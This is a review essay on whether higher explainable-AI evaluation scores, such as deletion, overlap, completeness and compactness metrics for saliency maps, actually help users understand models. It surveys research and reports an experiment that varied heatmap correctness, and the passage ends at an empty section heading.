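# Do higher explanation-quality scores mean that explanations help users?

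## The assumption that better-scoring explanations help people more

Explainable AI is machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. Its methods produce explanations, such as a colored image or a short list of the factors behind a decision. Researchers mostly judge these explanations by computing an explanation score, a number that rates some property of the explanation without involving human participants. They then tend to treat a better score as a sign that the explanation will help people more.

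Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) compared three ways of explaining why ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, labels a photograph of a goldfish "goldfish". Their own method, RISE, and two older ones, Grad-CAM and LIME, each produced a saliency map, which colors every pixel by how much it mattered to the label. To rank the maps, the researchers blanked out pixels in the order each map gave, most important first, and tracked the network's probability for "goldfish". The RISE map got the best deletion score, meaning that the probability fell soonest when its top pixels were removed. No person took part in this test, so the scores don't show whether someone who studied the RISE map would be better than someone who studied the LIME map at predicting how ResNet50 labels the next photograph, or quicker to notice a wrong label.

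### Why anyone wants an explanation

Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list the usual motives for explanations: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, safety standards for road vehicles, easier debugging, fairness, and trust that matches how reliable the system is. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that the need for explanations arises when developers state the problem incompletely. A clinical system may optimize cholesterol control but ignore whether patients will stick to the treatment. A lender may want a fair model but have no complete definition of fairness to test it against. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanations when the consequences are small or long use has validated the system, as with sorting mail by postal code. Most of these motives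 concern what an explanation should help a person do, such as find a bug or spot discrimination, so the natural test of an explanation is whether it measurably helps people.

Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations come up throughout the research on this question. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance. For an image, the features are pixels and the result is a saliency map. RISE computes these numbers by covering the image with thousands of random masks (8,000 for ResNet50) and recording the network's output for each. A pixel's importance is the average output over the masks that left it visible. A counterfactual explanation shows a changed input for which the model would have decided differently. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant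 who learns that an income 10,000 higher would have secured the loan. Feature attribution is more common in practice. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project; 24 had used feature attributions and nine had used counterfactuals.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how closely they match real use. At the most demanding level, which they call application-grounded, the intended users do the real task. For example, doctors who are shown the explanation diagnose patients, or students take a test after using a system that gives homework hints.

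Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on simplified tasks, so that lay participants can replace scarce experts. In forward simulation, for example, participants get an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what change to the input would alter the output.

Explanation scores are a form of functionally-grounded evaluation, which uses no human participants. It is cheap and needs no ethics approval. But Doshi-Velez and Kim say such scores suit kinds of models that experiments with people have already validated, a condition that later work often omits. A researcher who reports that a new method gives shorter explanations is relying on someone else having shown that shorter explanations help. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow scores for immature methods and for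 cases where experiments on people would be unethical. They left open which scores suit which applications.

Petsiuk and colleagues argue against having people rate the quality of explanations. Suppose a classifier recognizes a car partly by the road under it. An explanation that highlights the road is then accurate, but a human judge who expects to see the car highlighted will mark it down. This is a good reason not to measure an explanation's accuracy by people's expectations, but it has no bearing on whether an accurate explanation helps the person who receives it.

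### What the scores compute

Nauta and colleagues break explanation quality into twelve properties. Six concern content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity (whether a person can understand the features named). Three concern presentation: compactness, composition and confidence. The last three concern how well the explanation fits a user's needs (context), prior beliefs (coherence) and wish to interact (controllability). Correctness, completeness and compactness matter most here because researchers often score them and have begun to test them on people.

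**Correctness**, which many papers call faithfulness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. It is separate from whether the output was right: a correct explanation of a bad model will show bad reasons. The deletion score estimates it by removal. Let h(q) be the model's probability for its original label after someone removes a fraction q of the features, in order of stated importance. Then

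deletion score = ∫₀¹ h(q) dq,

the area under the falling curve, and lower is better. Take an invented case with removal in four equal steps. If the probability runs 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0, the area is about 0.21. If it runs 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0, the area is about 0.46, and the second explanation counts as less correct.

The insertion score starts from a blurred copy of the image, restores pixels in order of importance and measures the area under the rising probability curve, so higher is better. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blur because an oval patch on a blank canvas can make a classifier predict "balloon". Removing pixels causes a similar problem. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) point out in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* that the probability may fall because masking makes the image unnatural, regardless of what the masked pixels contributed.

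Published methods can differ only slightly on these scores. Averaged over the ImageNet validation images, with ResNet50 as the model, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108, LIME 0.122 and Grad-CAM 0.123 (lower is better). If better-scoring explanations help people more, RISE's explanations should help more than those of the other two methods, even though the scores differ by only about 0.015.

Another way to estimate correctness needs data for which the researcher knows where the relevant information lies, usually because the researcher generated it. If A is the region the explanation highlights and G the region that matters, then

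overlap = |A ∩ G| / |A ∪ G|,

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. Variants abound. The pointing game counts how often the single most important pixel falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all attribution that lands inside G. Relevance rank accuracy takes as many top-ranked pixels as G contains and reports the share of them that lie in G. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) reports mean rank accuracies of 0.72 for a method called layer-wise relevance propagation and 0.52 for Guided Grad-CAM, on questions that the model answered correctly. All of these scores assume that the model really relies on G, which even a very accurate model might not do.

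**Completeness** is how much of what drove the output the explanation covers. For one large family of attributions, Shapley values, there is a natural total to measure against. As Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, set out, the attributions φ₁, …, φ_d for d features add up to the model's output minus a baseline, the output the model would give on average with no feature known. If an explanation displays only a subset T of the features, its coverage is

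coverage(T) = Σ_{i in T} |φᵢ| / Σ_{all i} |φᵢ|.

Suppose a fraud model outputs 0.70 against a baseline of 0.10, and every feature pushes the output upward. The attributions then total 0.60, so a display of three features worth 0.45 together covers 75% of the total. Another check is to give the model only the features in the explanation and see whether its decision stays the same. Nauta and colleagues also count how often a simple stand-in model gives the same output as the original as a measure of completeness. They warn against treating this as a measure of correctness, because two models can agree on every output but compute it differently.

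**Compactness** is how small the explanation is. The plainest score is the number of features it names or, for a counterfactual, the number it changes. Where every feature has some attribution, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues use the ratio

‖φ‖₁ / ‖φ‖₂ = Σ|φᵢ| / √(Σφᵢ²),

where a lower value means that fewer features carry the weight. With 16 features the ratio is 1 if a single feature has all the attribution and 4 if all 16 share it equally.

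The three properties conflict with each other. For example, naming every feature brings coverage to 100% but makes the explanation as long as it can be. The scores also measure some of the same things. A deletion curve is steep only if the explanation ranks the features well and a few features account for most of the output. A good deletion score therefore reflects the other two properties as well as correctness, and the same explanation can score well on deletion and poorly on overlap, or the reverse.

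### What counts as a benefit to the user

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 user studies and grouped their outcomes into understanding, trust, usability, and the performance of a person and an AI system working together. Within each group, what people can do is distinct from what they report.

Forward simulation accuracy is the standard objective measure of understanding. Researchers measure joint performance by how accurate the final decisions are and how long they take. Some studies test whether participants detect undesired behavior, such as a model's use of a feature it should ignore. Doshi-Velez and Kim add discovering new facts and reducing discrimination. A measured gain on any of these can count as user benefit in the strict sense.

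Studies should report ratings of trust, satisfaction, clarity or confidence separately because they are opinions. In the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, explanations made people feel that they understood more, but the effects on tested understanding were mixed. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues record confidence alongside accuracy because a rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy is a warning sign. Agreement with the model is also a poor measure of benefit because it includes overreliance, which means following the model's advice when it is wrong.

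### Two links

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two links between a score like the goldfish map's deletion score and any of these outcomes. First, the explanation has to match the model's reasoning. Second, that match has to improve the user's understanding. Deletion and overlap scores are attempts to measure the first link. The second requires a person to notice what distinguishes the better map from the worse one, draw the right conclusion about the model and use it in the task at hand.

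Compactness has the same structure, although its first link is trivial because anyone can count features. Nauta and colleagues justify compactness by the limits of human cognition. Their argument is therefore a claim about people, and counting features does not test it.

When researchers rank explanation methods by score and conclude that the winner will help users more, they are using the score as a surrogate measure, an easier measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. This can be reasonable if someone has checked that higher scores lead to better outcomes for users. Baer and colleagues call that link largely untested, and theirs is the first experiment to vary the correctness of explanations over several controlled levels and measure understanding.

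### How often researchers involve users

Nobody has directly counted the tests of the second link, but there are counts of papers that involve users at all. The largest is in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), for which Suh, Hurley and colleagues worked with a librarian to search the Scopus database.

| Count | Papers | Share with a user study | Method |
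|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduce an explanation method, 2014–2020 | 22% | Manual review |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 on explainable AI | 0.7% | Keyword search, then manual review of 253 |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three machine learning conferences, 2023–2025 | 11% | Labels from a language model |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 79 from CVPR 2025 (computer vision) | 19% | Labels from a language model |
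| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 108 from ACL 2025 (language processing) | 20% | Labels from a language model |

The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for pairs of words such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback", but their list of terms did not include "study", so they would have missed a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study". They reply that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%.

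Moshkovitz and colleagues based their figures on what papers claim, using the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to read them. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time, but on only 25 spot checks spread over a list of 20 questions, so its accuracy on the question about user studies is uncertain. The difference between 22% and 11% does not show a decline, because the two counts cover different conferences and select papers differently. A fair estimate for the main AI conferences is somewhere between a tenth and a fifth. The counts exclude conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

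Researchers score explanations far more often than they test them with users. In the same 617 papers, 56% claim to test correctness, about five times the share that claim a user study. Gipiškis and Kurasova found the same preference for scores across eleven surveys of the field, and *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) still describes evaluation without people as dominant. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 practitioners, of whom 12 had used a quantitative measure to check their explanations and four had run a user study. Fifteen said they did not know how to check explanation quality.

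Many of the existing user studies are weak evidence of benefit. Only 23% of those in the review by Nauta and colleagues involved domain experts, or about 5% of all the papers that introduced a method. Among the 128 papers with human studies that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many just asked participants whether the explanation was explainable, yes or no. Even a careful study may compare a new method with no explanation, which doesn't show whether higher-scoring explanations help more. To test the second link, a study has to compare explanations with different scores and measure an outcome for the people who used each one. The percentages in the table are therefore upper limits on how often these papers tested it.

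## Why a higher score might, or might not, mean a more useful explanation

The best argument for trusting explanation scores is that people cannot learn how a model works from an explanation that misdescribes it. Suppose a saliency map highlights the goldfish when ResNet50 relied on the water around it. Someone who believes the map will wrongly expect the network to recognize a goldfish on a plate. In *M4*, a benchmark of correctness scores, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) warn that unfaithful explanations can deceive, and they call correctness a prerequisite for explanations that match human understanding.

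In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove that an explanation computed from a model can improve people's predictions of its output, provided they haven't already seen the output. Without an explanation, people can base their guesses only on the input and what they already believe. The explanation gives them information about the model. A picture that doesn't depend on the model gives them none, and scores can detect such pictures. Li and colleagues painted patches onto some photographs, changed those photographs' labels and trained networks on the result, so that a network could get the changed labels right only by using the patch. On ResNet50, three established methods found the patches almost perfectly (0.998 or better out of 1), while random and constant pictures scored below 0.08.

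Scores also take little effort to compute and are repeatable. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) computed 378,000 scores on about 327,000 saliency maps for their benchmark, LATEC, and released all of them for others to check. An experiment with people on that scale would be impractical.

Another advantage of scores is that they don't depend on how much users like an explanation. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) imagine keeping an explanation but replacing the system behind it with one that decides differently. Users would find the explanation just as convincing, although it would now be false. They also cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people used two decision aids. Participants rated one as more helpful and trustworthy but performed significantly better with the other.

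These are good reasons to reject false explanations when the goal is to understand a model. But researchers mostly use scores for finer choices, such as preferring RISE's maps to LIME's because of a small gap in deletion score. The argument doesn't show that such small differences between roughly accurate explanations matter to anyone.

### Scores for the same property disagree

If two correctness scores put the same maps in different orders, at most one of them can match the order in which the maps help people with a given task. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a check from psychological testing. They trained a small network to sort photographs into ten classes and scored four saliency methods on 10,000 test images. They added an edge detector as a placebo explanation: it draws outlines that look much like a saliency map but ignores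 the network. Then they asked whether a given score ranked the methods in the same order from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement between rankings and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same on every image and 0 if it is random. Researchers often consider anything under 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 when Tomsett and colleagues left out the edge detector, which had the steadiest rank.

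Small choices in the procedure also changed the ranking. A method called gradient × input came first when the researchers painted removed pixels in the average color, but SHAP came first when they used random colors. When they removed the least important pixels first, which should reward the same methods, the ranking reversed and the edge detector was among the best. They suggest this happened because an edge detector gives low importance to large areas of plain color, and painting over those areas with the average color removes little that the network needs. Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one set of images. They present the results as an illustration of what can go wrong and do not claim that every score is unreliable.

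Larger benchmarks have found similar disagreement. Li and colleagues correlated five correctness scores across many combinations of network and explanation method. The highest correlation between any two scores was about 0.6, and several pairs of scores were uncorrelated. A score based on removing features in order, starting with the most important, had a correlation of only 0.29 with another score computed partly from the same removal curve. *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read documents, reports that one correctness score correlated moderately with others (about 0.5 to 0.65) and that two correlated with none.

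Klein and colleagues ranked 17 methods on each of 11 correctness scores and tested whether a method's ranks varied less than random ranks would. On images, the ranks varied less than random ones in 44% of cases on average. This was true in every case for a method called Expected Gradients and in no case for occlusion, which blanks out parts of the image. A test on only 11 ranks can miss moderate agreement, so the ranks in the other 56% of cases may not be random. Still, two similar scores can rank the same method very differently. Grad-CAM, one of the methods behind the goldfish maps, ranked 12th on the deletion score and third on another score that also works by removing features.

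Scores can also agree without measuring the right thing. The three compactness scores in LATEC agreed closely, and all rated Grad-CAM's maps as less compact than most, but those maps looked more localized and less noisy than others to the researchers. The scores treat each pixel separately, so a few scattered dots score as more compact than one solid patch. Klein and colleagues therefore advise caution with compactness results on images.

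Some of the conflict may be unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information, such as a person's height in inches and in centimeters. Two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between models, which makes it unstable. A ranking that treats the features as tied is incomplete because it doesn't order them.

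Defenders of scores can reply that disagreement between scores is a reason to choose one more carefully. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the general idea of faithfulness doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model, which comparisons would test that claim, or how to combine their results. For example, a lender's refusal letter that names low income could mean that a higher income would have changed the decision, or only that income counted against the applicant. These claims need different tests, so an auditor who knows which one matters can choose the score that tests it.

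This reply works for an auditor with a specific claim to test, but accepting it means giving up on any general ranking of methods. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) counts 41 scores in the literature and finds that few come with a threshold for what is good. Klein and colleagues found that rankings mostly carried over between datasets and between networks, though not between photographs and 3D data. But *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, a 2024 benchmark, found that rankings could diverge under different evaluation settings.

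Another reply is to test explanations where the right answer is known, as Li and colleagues did with their painted patches and *XAI-Units* (2025) does with small synthetic cases. Such tests avoid much of the dispute about what to measure. However, while the patch test separated real methods from placebos, it could not distinguish between the three established methods, which scored 0.998, 0.999 and 1.000. On present evidence, correctness scores are much better for identifying bad explanations than for ranking decent ones.

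### A correct explanation can be too much to take in

Even a perfectly reliable correctness score would not measure whether a reader can use the explanation. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a large linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A full list of the weights is an entirely faithful explanation, but nobody could use it to check a decision. Even a short list may not help some readers. Schuff and colleagues point out that a linear model's weights are useless to someone with dyscalculia.

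People can also misread explanations that look simple. Schuff and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people read heat maps that shade each word of a text by its importance. Irrelevant factors such as word length distorted how important people thought the words were. Users act on their impression of the colors, which a correctness score doesn't capture because it measures only the numbers behind the heat map.

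One remedy is to score compactness as well and look for explanations that do well on both, but these may be hard to find. In LATEC's image results, Expected Gradients was among the best methods for correctness but last of 17 on all three compactness scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation was first on compactness, but its average rank for correctness was 12.5. Klein and colleagues relate this trade-off partly to the compactness formulas, which give higher scores to smaller sets of features. Layer-wise relevance propagation tends to pick out very few features, so it does well on those scores but leaves out important features.

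Someone therefore has to decide how much accuracy or coverage to give up for brevity, and explanation scores don't provide a rule for this. Shorter explanations are also not always better. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes an audit in which a decision-maker had to judge whether a model's training data included toxic comments. The explanation listed between one and five of the model's internal features. Three features already held nearly all the useful information, yet the gain in accuracy rose from 2 percentage points with three features to 4 with five. The decision-maker was a language model standing in for a person, so the result is weak evidence of how much a human reader can absorb.

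### When a more complete explanation helps and when it harms

The right length can depend on the task even when the model is trivially simple. Take an invented model that computes

f = 3a + 2b + c

for an input where a = b = c = 1. The output is 6, of which a contributes 3, b contributes 2 and c contributes 1. The model assigns one class if the output is above some boundary and another class if it is below.

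A user sees the input with some features highlighted and has to predict, for each feature, whether removing it alone (setting it to zero) would change the class. The user makes the natural assumption that removing a highlighted feature changes the class and removing any other feature does not. Removing a leaves an output of 3, removing b leaves 4 and removing c leaves 5, so the right predictions depend on where the class boundary lies.

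| Class boundary | Removals that flip the class | Right predictions with a highlighted (50% of the total) | With a and b highlighted (83%) | With all three highlighted (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | none | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 3.5 | a | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 4.5 | a, b | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 5.5 | a, b, c | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With the boundary at 3.5, a user shown both a and b highlighted gets one fewer question right than a user shown only a, because they expect removing b to flip the class and it doesn't. With the boundary at 4.5, the same extra highlight helps the user get one more question right. Completeness rises from 50% to 83% in both cases, and every highlight picks features in their true order of importance, so the wrong answer isn't caused by an error in the explanation. Preferring the shortest explanation doesn't work either, because highlighting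 only a is the best choice at 3.5 and the worst at 5.5.

The user's rule is admittedly crude. A user who saw the three contributions, the total and the boundary could subtract and get every prediction right. But this changes both what the display contains and how the user reads it. The completeness score doesn't depend on the boundary or the reading rule, so users can make better or worse predictions from explanations with the same score.

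Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result about a large family of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. As with Shapley values, their attributions add up to the output minus a baseline. They are also linear, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the models' separate attributions. For fairly rich classes of models, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at some ordinary questions about a model's behavior, such as whether it uses a spurious feature or what change would reverse its decision. The theorem does not show how often these failures occur in practice.

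Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. In the invented example, someone who wants to know whether removing b changes the predicted class can set b to zero and run the model.

### What happens when a score becomes the target

Schuff and colleagues argue that even if a study showed that systems with higher scores serve their users better, the finding could stop holding. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Developers would build new systems to raise the score, and the systems in the original study would no longer resemble the ones in use. The finding would not cover the new systems, whose high scores might come from features that do not help users. The risk is greatest on leaderboards that rank systems by one number.

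In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) dramatically raised two common scores for explanations that highlight words in a text, without changing the model's predictions or its explanations on ordinary texts. A user would therefore see no difference. The first score, comprehensiveness, measures how much the model's output drops when the highlighted words are deleted. The second, sufficiency, measures how well the output holds up when only those words remain. Both scores depend on texts with words missing, which look unlike ordinary texts, so a model can behave differently on them and normally everywhere else.

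A score can unintentionally favor methods that work in a similar way to the score itself. Li and colleagues note that LIME, which did well on language models in their benchmark, partly overlaps with two of the scores in how it computes explanations, because all three perturb the input and observe the output. RISE has a similar advantage on the deletion score because it builds its maps by masking pixels.

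Schuff and colleagues suggest using several scores at once to limit gaming, because a system that games one may not improve on the others. The trick that Hsia and colleagues found requires control over the model. A researcher comparing explanation methods on a fixed model that someone else trained is therefore much less likely to be misled by it than a regulator scoring a model that its developer has tuned for the test. Goodhart's law is a weaker objection to occasional, independent measurement than to competition for the highest score.

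### What readers bring to an explanation

Chen and colleagues separate three things that a person might understand: what the model will output, what the right answer is, and whether the model is wrong. Explanation methods compute their results from the model alone, and Chen and colleagues prove that this is enough to help people predict the output. They also prove that once people have seen the output, such an explanation cannot improve their understanding of the right answer or of the model's errors unless they have some knowledge of the task.

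The proof assumes that the output is already the model's best guess at the truth. Given the input and the model, the explanation then adds no information about whether that guess is right. People who know nothing about the task can do no better than follow the model every time.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who has to sort articles by topic but cannot read human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with the sports category. But the alien still can't tell whether the article is about sports, because unlike a human reader, it doesn't know what basketball is. Raising the explanation's correctness score would not give the alien that knowledge.

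Prior knowledge can also mislead. Chen and colleagues discuss a model that detects fake hotel reviews and treats the word "Chicago" as important. Most readers would think a city's name has nothing to do with honesty and would trust the prediction less. But the word was informative in this dataset, because paid writers had invented reviews of Chicago hotels, and people who make up a review tend not to mention particular streets or neighborhoods. An accurate explanation could therefore lead a reader to reject a correct answer. But a reader who worked out why "Chicago" mattered would learn something about fake reviews from the same explanation.

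The accompanying experiments fit the theory, although the researchers say the experiments don't test the theorems directly. Participants agreed with the model more often when the researchers anonymized the display so that participants couldn't apply their intuitions, and also when an explanation matched their intuitions.

Under this theory, correctness is still important for debugging. Developers often know the right answers for their test cases, so when they better understand what the model does, they can also see where it goes wrong. For other users, Chen and colleagues propose adding information about errors to the explanation itself, for instance that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important feature. Readers could use that information even if they had no intuition about why Chicago matters. Including it would not raise any of the usual scores for correctness,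 completeness or compactness.

### Whether readers can use or check the information

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept a model's advice only to the extent that it lets them check the advice. Their main example is a model that predicts whether a maze has a path to the exit. When it predicts that one exists, the explanation is a drawing of that path. Tracing the path takes seconds, while solving the maze takes much longer, so the person can catch mistakes even if the model is often wrong. The check can confirm that a path exists but can't rule it out, since an invalid path doesn't prove that no valid one exists.

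A list of important features rarely allows this kind of check. The model may give a believable reason for a wrong answer. It may also give a bad reason for a right answer, which leaves the person to solve the problem alone. Whether an explanation allows the check depends more on the task than on the format. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted phrases in a movie review don't confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may reach a different verdict at the end.

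Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies to see when a person and a model together did better than either alone. They judged that 24 of the explanations did not let people check the model's advice. The pair beat both the person and the model alone in only three of those 24 cases, and in all three it also did so when people saw the advice and the model's confidence but no explanation. All five explanations that did allow checking led to better joint performance. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published, so it needs confirmation from studies that classify them in advance.

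If Fok and Weld are right, an explanation can help users verify an answer even if it misdescribes how the model reached it. They compare this to a person who finds an answer by intuition and then justifies it with an argument that played no part in finding it. Others can still use that argument to verify the answer. On this view, the claim that nobody can learn the truth from a misleading explanation holds for truths about the model but not for truths about the case at hand. Fok and Weld limit their thesis to individual decisions and accept that faithful explanations may be useful for debugging and audits.

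Guo and colleagues start from how much an explanation could possibly add. An explanation is computed from the input features and the model's prediction, so a perfectly rational person who already has both gains nothing from it:

R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction),

where R is the best expected payoff from the information in the brackets. Real people do not extract everything from the features, and any benefit must come from helping them do so. That sets a ceiling on the benefit, which is the payoff from perfect use of the features minus the payoff from knowing only how common each outcome is. In a medical example in which a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy, the ceiling was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the payoff without any information about the patient. The ceiling depends on the task and is the same for every explanation method. Where it is close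 to zero, a better explanation score has almost nothing to improve.

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews and found that heat maps from LIME raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), while heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Most of the gain therefore didn't require a correct explanation. One possible reason, noted by Fok and Weld, is that people can follow a model more just because it comes with an explanation, whatever the explanation's quality. This raises accuracy when the model is better than the person, but it also produces overreliance. Fok and Weld list the same study as one where explanations did not help people outperform the model. That is compatible with the gain in accuracy, because people can improve a good deal and still do worse than the model alone.

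Guo and colleagues reject the idea that an explanation has to be checkable. Telling people that a model is often wrong doesn't let them verify a particular answer, but it can help by prompting them to rely on their own knowledge. This account is broader than Fok and Weld's. It can also explain the maze example, since an ideal reasoner wouldn't need the drawn path but a person with limited time does. Fok and Weld's rule is easier to apply when designing an explanation for a specific decision. Neither account gives much support for ranking explanations by correctness alone, and Guo and colleagues state that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for improving human understanding.

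They suggest an inexpensive step before any study of explanations, in which a sample of people do the task without explanations and researchers estimate how much useful information those people miss. A second reanalysis looked at people judging whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing that participants hadn't already worked out themselves, and none of the four kinds changed accuracy by more than 2 percentage points.

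## Experiments that vary how correct an explanation is

The most direct way to test whether correctness matters to users is to vary only correctness and measure how well people do. Comparing real methods such as RISE and LIME can't isolate the effect of correctness, because their maps also differ in sharpness and clutter. Baer and colleagues instead built their own explanations at four fixed levels of correctness and gave each level to a separate group of about 50 people.

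### How the experiment worked

Participants saw a time series, in this case a curve of 200 points, and predicted whether an AI would sort it into Class A or Class B. Baer and colleagues made each curve by adding two parts:

x = n + f,

where n is a random walk, a line that drifts up and down by chance, and f decides the class. The part f is zero except in one stretch of 30 points, where it adds a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B. That stretch could fall anywhere on the curve. The random walk has peaks and valleys of similar size, so it is hard to find the deciding one by eye.

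A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve that the AI had supposedly used. Even a fully correct heatmap did not reveal the class, so participants still had to look at the highlighted part and work out, over many examples, that a peak there meant class A and a valley meant class B.

To lower the correctness, the researchers slid the highlight to the left or right. In the 85% group, 85% of the highlight still covered the deciding stretch and the rest covered an uninformative part of the curve next to it. In the other groups, the share was 100%, 70% or 55%. The overlap score, which divides the shared area by the combined area, works out to 1 for the 100% group, 0.74 for 85%, 0.54 for 70% and 0.38 for 55%. The researchers then added the same kind of noise and smoothing at every level, so that all the heatmaps looked like the output of a real method and none looked more reliable than another.

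The researchers fixed the classes themselves, without an AI model, and presented them as an AI's decisions. With a real model, they could not have set correctness to an exact level, because they could not have been certain which part of the curve the model relied on. A deletion score would not have solved this problem, because its value depends on how the researcher removes features. The abstract curves also stopped participants from relying on what they already knew, whereas most people can guess that a classifier will label a picture of a goldfish "goldfish" even when the saliency map is bad.

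The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. They made 20 predictions with feedback on the AI's answer, then 20 more without feedback. The main outcome was accuracy on the second 20. Half of the curves were Class A, so guessing would give 50% accuracy on average.

### What participants learned from the heatmaps

Average accuracy was 69.0% with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% at 85% correctness, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. For each of five comparisons planned in advance, Baer and colleagues tested whether the less correct heatmaps lowered accuracy. Failing to detect a loss doesn't show that there is none, so they also ran a non-inferiority test to see whether they could rule out a loss of 10 percentage points (two extra errors in 20 predictions) or more.

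| Correctness levels compared | Change in accuracy, in points (95% confidence interval) | Evidence of a loss | Loss of 10 points or more ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) | No (p = .059) | No |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | Yes (p < .001) | No |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | Yes (p < .001) | No |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 (−14.2 to −1.9) | Yes (p = .006) | No |
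| 55% against 70% | −1.9 (−7.0 to 3.2) | No (p = .232) | Yes |

The researchers did not adjust for making five comparisons, but all three losses would still be significant after the usual adjustment, which divides the significance level of .05 by five. The firmest results are that participants made about three fewer correct predictions out of 20 with explanations that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The comparison of 85% with 100% most resembles a choice between two decent explanation methods, but it is inconclusive because the data are consistent with both a loss of almost 15 points and a tiny gain.

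In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 members predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, which someone guessing would do about once in 170 attempts, while many of the others stayed close to chance. Nobody in the 70% and 55% groups got more than 15 right. So the less correct heatmaps mainly reduced how many people learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. The 100% group's average was clearly above chance by the seventh training trial, while the averages of the other three groups never clearly rose above chance during training.

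Even with perfect heatmaps, more than half of the participants did not become good at predicting the AI. Baer and colleagues can't explain why. One clue is that 23 people across the four groups, including six in the 100% group, described only the heatmap and not the curve beneath it when asked what pattern the AI used. For example, they wrote that the AI focused on the hot areas. These people may not have realized that the highlight marked where to look.

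Answers to the same question showed that some people could predict the AI but could not state its rule. Among the 23 accurate predictors in the 100% group, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine named something else and two reported no pattern. Some may have known the rule but struggled to put an abstract shape into words. The 85% group did no worse than the 100% group at naming the right pattern, with 17 of 51 people doing so against 14 of 51. At 70% correctness, four of 50 named it, and at 55%, two of 48 did. But nine of the 17 in the 85% group scored below 80% on the predictions, so naming the pattern did not guarantee that someone could use it.

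Participants' ratings of their own understanding poorly reflected what they had learned. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This fell only to 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%, where people predicted little better than chance. Ratings correlated with accuracy only in the 100% group, and not strongly (.28 to .43).

### A threshold, or a floor

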